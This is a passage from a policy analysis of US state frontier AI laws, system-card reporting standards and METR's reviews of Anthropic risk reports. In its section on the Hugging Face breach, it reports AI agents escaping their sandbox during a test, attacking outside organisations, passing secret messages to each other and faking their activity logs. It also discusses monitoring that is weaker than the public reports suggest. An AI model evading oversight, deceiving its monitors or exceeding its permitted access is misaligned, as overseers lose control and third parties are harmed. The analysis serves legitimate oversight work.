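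A company can also weaken its voluntary policy without triggering SB 53's duty to publish a justification. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned voluntary promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies, so a company would risk violating it by claiming to follow a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that it had secretly dropped.

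Google and xAI each faced disputes over missing model cards in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. Before the card came out, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not shared the results.

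SB 53 would make both Google's and xAI's delays harder to defend for a covered model. A developer must report even on a release it calls experimental, unless it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have argued that it was collecting feedback, but that argument is weak if anyone can use the model for ordinary work. The law also requires large developers to summarise their test results, so xAI could not have complied just by saying that tests had taken place.

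In January 2026, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images that its Grok chatbot had made of people without their consent, as described in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The investigation did not concern system cards.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

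SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
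2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. This was the office's view of the law, not a court ruling.

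The first three kinds of incident are easy to exclude. Nobody was physically hurt. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but if there are no mass casualties, the damage must exceed $1 billion. A $5 million loss to Hugging Face would have been 0.5% of that amount.

The fourth is less clear. Arnold and Llerena reviewed its conditions in July and thought each one uncertain. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this, so "deceptive" was debatable. The attack happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation seems mistaken, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

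The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage somewhat, and that this breach fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. The counterargument is that a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks a third party has shown two of the dangers the law lists, even if the damage was small this time.

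METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another research group. In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This evidence makes the deception condition much easier to meet but leaves the question of catastrophic risk open. A developer deciding within 15 days whether to report would often lack such evidence, which is a weakness in the definition. As Arnold and Llerena argue, the purpose of a report is to produce this information, so the law should not require developers to have it before they report.

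A report would have given the state little information and the public almost none. It must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. The public learned about the breach from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and later from researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. Those researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated the incident.

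The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, because a state office that received hundreds of trivial reports could miss an important one. But the law's definition of a reportable incident also did not cover cases, disclosed later, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI breach, although he told KQED he still considers SB 53 strong.

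Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is hard for outsiders to check, because a lack of incident reports could mean that no serious incidents occurred or that companies decided none of theirs qualified.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

The breach changed OpenAI's public position on the law. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company called on 21 August for SB 53 to go beyond reporting. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious events, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

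Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI made the same argument about compliance costs when it lobbied against state rules in 2025. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by applying the new duties only to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement. They would also need to widen the definition of a reportable incident for a duty to monitor to leave the public better informed.

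The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. By then OpenAI had found more incidents. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that the company had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had misbehaved and had bypassed the organisations' security controls or affected their websites or services.

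On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. OpenAI had given assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but the state alleges that it knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that the models had already escaped.

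The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the state, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, even an investigator with legal powers could not quickly establish how many incidents there had been, and the confidential reports under SB 53 would not have filled the gap. No court has ruled on these allegations.

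The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53, but not SB 53. The older laws have practical advantages. SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the breach, and it cannot stop a company from running dangerous tests that its own framework allows. In a nuisance case, a court can order a company to end the danger. Unfair competition law carries smaller penalties, up to $2,500 per violation, but courts may count each person misled as a separate violation, and 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

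SB 53 could still be relevant, because unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes, and SB 53 states that its duties add to those in existing law. The state's claim that OpenAI gave false assurances about its testing also resembles a claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk. If the state brought that claim, OpenAI could argue that it gave the assurances reasonably and in good faith, and the court would need to see what OpenAI's staff knew about the escaped models when the company gave those assurances.

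## What outside reviewers find in system cards

California's attorney general can subpoena a developer's internal records, but almost everyone else who wants to judge a model's safety has only the system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a card needs to contain for these readers to assess its test results. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies before publishing the first version of their standard in August 2025. The standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

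### The 28 criteria

STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the card should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would raise or rule out concern, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
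| Drawing out ability | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts and tools used |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did, or another yardstick if there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected future results, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

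At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to a single test because some are alternatives. For example, tests graded by people have different criteria from tests graded by a program.

Publishing every detail of a test could help someone build a weapon. STREAM therefore lets a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

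The standard grades the reporting, not the test itself, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test. An expert who read the description could at least see the flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent. There is also a warning from medicine, because the journals in the COMPare study endorsed reporting guidelines but still published many misreported trials.

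### How little one score tells a reader

Suppose a card reports that a model scored 61% on a test of laboratory skills that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer concludes that the risk is low. A reader would need at least five more facts to judge that conclusion.

The number of questions determines how much luck could have affected the score. If the model answered 20 of 33 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

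1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.17,

so the model's true rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 44% to 78%. With 330 questions, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

The version matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse to answer. If the model refused six questions and the developer marked them wrong, it got 20 right out of the 27 it attempted, or 74%. Someone who got around the refusals might get answers that accurate.

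A low score is weak evidence of low ability if the developer made little effort to get the model to perform well. A model that answers once, with no tools, may do much worse than the same model with a search engine and several attempts.

A reader also needs a human score for comparison. A model that scores 61% on the test is ahead of specialists if they average 40%, but well behind them if they average 90%.

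Finally, the reader needs to know what score would have worried the developer, because a developer that set no threshold beforehand could have called almost any result low. If the threshold had been 75%, a result of 61% with a margin of 17 points would not safely rule out the danger.

The invented test has 33 questions because the private test of biological weapons knowledge in Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 had 33. The card included no sample question. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

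### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each chemical or biological benchmark, they judged whether the card met each applicable criterion fully, partly or not at all. Two researchers usually graded a benchmark separately, then settled disagreements with the third. The team sent its judgements to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

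Together, the three cards at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and fully met eight, counting a criterion as met if the card met it for any one benchmark. No single benchmark met nearly as many. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented benchmark met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. The developers could therefore have improved their cards considerably by copying one another's reporting practices.

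None of the cards met the other seven criteria. Three of these omissions stood out:

- No card printed a sample question from a benchmark.
- No card fully described how the developer had tried to draw out the model's ability.
- No card stated concretely what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

Developers may have had reasons to withhold sample questions and prompting methods. A sample question can reveal sensitive information, and later models may learn the answer if it appears online. Prompting methods can be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with details such as the pathogen's name removed, and letting an outside body check the prompting methods.

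The third omission is harder to excuse because it involves no dangerous detail. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but not how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. Without some indication of this in advance, a developer can find a reason to dismiss each bad score after seeing it. Drug trial sponsors have to name their main outcome at the start to prevent the same problem. The indication need not be a rigid formula, which could produce silly results in a young science, and some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together.

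These findings don't show that the companies broke a rule. They published the cards before STREAM existed, and even SB 53, which came into force later, requires only a "summary" of the assessments and results. A card could leave out all seven items and still comply with the law.

Reed and colleagues chose to compare cards that were among the most detailed at the time, so other developers probably did worse. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. They thought that cards were becoming more detailed, so the scores may not describe the much longer cards of 2026. The study also left out trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, which can be better evidence of danger than a benchmark.

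### One virology test, two answer formats

All three cards reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The companies did not all use the same version of the test, which makes their results harder to compare.

OpenAI and Google used an early version of SecureBio's test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Anthropic used the format SecureBio now recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. A model guessing among four options has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a single correct answer, but only a 1 in 15 chance of picking the right set if any combination could be correct.

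OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its older model o1. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling, so they hid a clear improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out. But a reader who saw two scores of 59% would naturally conclude that the new model was no better at virology.

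Comparing companies is riskier still. If a rival's model scored 50% in the harder format, it would look weaker than o3, which is listed at 59% on OpenAI's card, even though it would beat o3 by six points if both took the same test.

The cards also gave different supporting details. Google printed margins of error for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google's chart of six tests compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Geminis, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the chart, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. However, the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

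Companies can adapt newer measures in the same way. The research group Epoch AI designed a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its own version in 2026. A reader would have to know what Anthropic changed before comparing its figure with Epoch's figure for another company's model.

Even scores from the same company can be graded under different rules. Anthropic later corrected a score on its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any difference between the original score and one produced by the new grading method would have reflected partly the models and partly the change in grading.

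### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than safety tests. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, from where it got its training data to whether it protects whistleblowers. Two team members scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or only that it put little effort into the exercise.

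| Area | Questions | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power | 34 | 9.2 | 0–34 |
| The model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards | 30 | 13.8 | 5–28 |
| Use of the model after release | 36 | 17.8 | 7–33 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less on the 34 questions about resources. Companies did better on safety testing, but they often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may be reproducing memorized answers.

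Some of the information was public but so hard to find that specialists overlooked it, and ordinary readers are unlikely to find it either. For six companies that did not submit their own reports, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found useful information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and it missed information that they had found on an average of eight.

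The index's list of companies is also incomplete. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part, and none of them has a score. One company explained that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy.

### Did companies become less open?

The index's average score fell between 2024 and 2025 partly because the set of companies changed. But Wan and colleagues also list six companies whose scores fell, all of which had submitted their own information in 2024.

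| Company | Change in score | Who compiled the 2025 information |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers |

The way the researchers collected information could explain part of Mistral's fall. In 2024, companies filled in reports for the index, and each used its report to disclose new information on about 17 questions on average. A company that stopped taking part lost an easy opportunity to publish such information. But Anthropic also stopped taking part, and it lost only 5 points.

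The criteria also changed. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. A company that had met 60 of the 100 old criteria and changed nothing about what it disclosed would see its score fall to 38 if it met 6 of the 9 unchanged criteria, 18 of the 36 revised ones and 14 of the 55 new ones.

Many of the revisions made the standard stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as uninformative as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. It also had to publish a test's code and prompts to get credit for the test being reproducible.

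These were sensible improvements, but because of them, the lower average is only weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The differences between companies are somewhat better evidence. Amazon and Meta both submitted information in both years and faced the same new questions, yet Amazon lost 2 points and Meta lost 29. The new questions may have suited Amazon better, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

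The clearest sign of a retreat is a company withholding a fact it used to publish. Wan and colleagues found some cases of this and describe one. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. A change in the questions can't explain that. Training AI21's model had taken 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, but for the largest developers, whether the law covers them depends on this figure.

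### Reviewers who read the unpublished version

Reviewers who read only the public text can tell when a developer explained a test badly, but they can't learn of a test or an incident that the developer never mentioned. METR had access to unpublished material when it reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, though some parts needed more analysis. In May, METR (2026) was much harsher about a different report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

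Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. A reader who saw only the totals could not have caught this. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review seems to have improved the report.

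The most revealing reviews concern Anthropic's next report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on several arguments, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm unnoticed, that undetected severe and general misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did try to cause a catastrophe. If these arguments were independent, a weakness in one would matter less because the others would still hold.

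Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. They said the report was "far from adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

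Anthropic and METR gave the same risk rating for different reasons, which a table of ratings would not show. If a model is safe because its developer can detect and stop bad behaviour, its successor may be safe too, but if it is safe mainly because it lacks the necessary skill, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model.

The internal report included some examples that the public one left out. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. Developers can have good reasons to keep such examples private, since a detailed account of how a model escaped notice could help someone repeat it. But if a developer publishes its monitoring successes and withholds some of its failures, readers will overestimate the monitoring, even if every published sentence is accurate.

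The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers did not check the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic could also have cut any passage or blocked publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The published criticism is strong, which suggests that the veto did not soften it much. But when a developer has a veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked other reviews, just as readers of medical journals can't see unpublished trials.

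### What redaction hid about the pace of research

In November METR published two more reviews, with much wider access than before. They concerned whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could leave people less time to notice and fix problems with each new model. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at twice the previous pace of progress. In the public report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

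Anthropic was less sure in private than in its public report, according to Brinsa, a commentator who compared the report with METR's findings. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

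The public statement was literally consistent with a factor of 1.97, but many readers would have assumed the factor was comfortably below 2. The gap of 0.03 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's own estimate for the period after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, was about 1.9. Other reasonable assumptions gave factors anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa. No honest report could have stated confidently whether the factor was above or below 2.

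Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This reason is commercial, but it could also be about safety, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger under review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

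METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement, in its words, "much more than would be ideal".

The private evidence on both monitoring and research speed was less reassuring than the public text. These two examples show that a score based on public text can be too high. STREAM and the transparency index would give the same marks to two developers that published identical accounts of their monitoring, even if only one had withheld serious failures. Two examples from one company aren't enough to conclude that developers mostly redact bad news, and Anthropic let METR publish both findings.

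Differences in access also make it harder to compare companies fairly. Anthropic has drawn several published criticisms partly because it let METR read its private reports. A developer that refused would have no such discrepancies on record and would look better in a comparison that counted them.

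## New York, Illinois and the European Union: registration, audits and reports to a regulator

METR could read Anthropic's unpublished reports only because Anthropic let it, and another developer could refuse. New York and Illinois have passed laws that depend less on developers' voluntary cooperation. From January 2027 New York will require the largest developers to register with a state office, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an independent auditor every year. In the European Union, most large developers have agreed to send the regulator a much fuller report than the public sees.

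### New York's register

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. An early version required outside evaluations of models, but lawmakers removed that requirement after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

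The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies California's SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue, its transparency report and its ban on misleading statements. But SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its safety framework, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that writes only that it consults outside experts when helpful could therefore find that harder to defend in New York.

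The main addition is registration. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement must give:

- the company's name and every name it does business under;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its major owners;
- three people the state can contact.

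A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and few have an owner that large. Anthropic therefore has to tell New York less about its owners now that it has gone public, though securities law separately requires large shareholders to identify themselves.

The statement does not have to name any models. This limits its use for checking system cards, because the number of cards due depends on the number of models released. Suppose a registered company releases five covered models in a year and publishes four cards. The register would show that the company exists, but not that it released a fifth model. The state office could fix this without a new law, because the Act lets it prescribe the form and decide what else the statement must contain.

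Another weakness of the public list is that it will name only the companies that have filed. If twelve companies qualify and ten register, someone will have to find the other two by other means. Illinois will publish a similar list, so companies that appear on only one of the two would be an obvious place to start. Neither state will list frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, which are also the ones outsiders are least likely to know about.

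The registration section of New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a company that fails to register, or that files false information and does not correct it. A full year would cost $365,000, less than seven hours' revenue for a company at the threshold. The daily penalty is added to any others. Operating without a statement would also be openly unlawful, which probably worries a well-known company more than the money does.

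### The office and its 72-hour reports

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will run the register. The large developers pay for it through a levy, so it should not have to compete with other agencies for a budget, as New York City's consumer department did while enforcing the hiring-software law. The office is still very small. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

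DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's limit stays at $1 million. Only large developers can face these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they don't.

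New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline will change less than it seems to, because New York copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California's emergency office decided that the breach did not meet that definition. On the same reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach in New York either.

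The Act is also unclear about when the 72 hours begin. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, "or" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois law has only the second trigger. Suppose engineers find convincing evidence of an incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, but their managers do not formally decide that it was one until noon on Monday 15 March. Illinois law would require the report by noon on Thursday 4 March. In New York, the developer could argue that it had until noon on 18 March. A court might well reject that argument because it would make the second trigger pointless, but the securities rule on cyberattacks already lets listed companies count from their own formal decision.

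The public will see very little of these reports. New York exempts them from its public records law, along with the summaries that large developers must send DIGIT about risks from models they use in-house. DIGIT will publish anonymous totals every year from 2028. It may also pass reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would let California and Illinois compare what a developer had told each of them.

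The Act does not require anyone to check what developers send, whether by audit or otherwise, and does not expressly allow DIGIT to inspect a developer's test records. It also has no whistleblower protections, although Spangler reports that the attorney general has promoted a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development. In November the state announced a research centre that will examine whether AI systems are safe and secure, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre could test released models as any customer can, but the Act gives it no access to unreleased models or to a company's own results.

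DIGIT's most important power may be its authority to make rules, which it has not used yet. The Act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. California's law gives no agency a comparable power to add to what developers must disclose.

### What an Illinois auditor must check

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House passed it unamended by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Registration and incident reporting begin in January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. A bill in Michigan would also require them, but CSIS did not think it was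 close to passing.

Lawyers and campaigners have described the audit's scope differently:

| Source | What the audit covers |
|---|---|
| Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) | Compliance with the Act |
| NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* | Compliance with the developer's own published framework |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains the duty to follow the framework, the transparency report and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit that checked only adherence to the framework would be incomplete.

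This makes the audit a partial test of whether a system card is true. Suppose a card reports that a model scored 61% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, well below the developer's danger threshold of 75%. An auditor with the internal records could find that the developer ran the test three times and that the model scored 78% on one run. If the card did not mention that run, the auditor would have to consider whether the summary of results was misleading.

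But the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun the test. If the developer tested the model badly and recorded 61% every time, the records would match the card and the auditor could approve both. As NYU Stern's centre notes, the Act also doesn't ask auditors to judge what a model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. The centre calls the requirement "relatively modest" and points out that experts still disagree about how to measure safety. In Gujarat, by contrast, someone could measure the smoke from the same chimney again.

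The audit also seems to leave out incident reports, because the duty to file them is in Section 15, outside the part of the Act that the auditor must examine. The auditor would still review the developer's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, since the framework has to cover them. But a developer with good written procedures could decide that a serious event did not have to be reported, and the Act would not clearly require the auditor to question that decision.

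A vague framework makes the audit easier to pass, because the auditor may find no promise specific enough for the company to have broken. NYU Stern's centre therefore argues that the audit will serve its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. But the Act gives developers a reason to stay vague, since failing to follow the framework is itself a violation and the auditor must describe material deviations in writing. Cooley warns clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits.

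### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

In Illinois, the developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract. The state doesn't limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported much more honestly once plants could no longer choose them, though that reform also changed auditors' pay and added repeat measurements.

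Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but there is no agreed, detailed equivalent yet for the safety of frontier models. Auditors must also have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the subject, and few people have that expertise. NYU Stern's centre hopes that the demand created by the law will produce more auditors and better methods. That is plausible, and the delay until 2028 allows some time for it to happen.

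Auditors have a right to all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of published documents. This gives them much more to work with than a system card does. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. Such limits can protect secrets worth billions of dollars, but they make it harder to recheck a figure after the visit.

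The finished report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also set out the auditor's methods, the type of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information removed and explain why.

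The developer must also send the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general, and if they ask for access to the report, the Act again allows redactions. They might still obtain the full text in an investigation, since another clause keeps any unredacted copy they hold out of public records. But an official who receives only the annual report may know no more than a member of the public. Illinois regulators could then have to take much of the auditor's reasoning on trust, as METR's readers did after Anthropic's redactions.

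A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a company that cared only about the fine would save money by skipping the first audit but could lose money by skipping the second. The audit requirement is easier to enforce than most duties in frontier AI law. The report is due every year and the list of registered developers shows who must file one, so the attorney general would know immediately if an audit were missing.

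The Illinois General Assembly also required developers to make the safety summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that people could more easily verify claims about models. But it didn't prescribe common fields, so a program might be able to open two companies' files without being able to compare them.

Employees may turn out to be a better source of information than the file or the audit. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for safety concerns and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the complaints with its officers and directors every quarter, but must not share a complaint with anyone accused in it.

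### What Europe's AI Office receives

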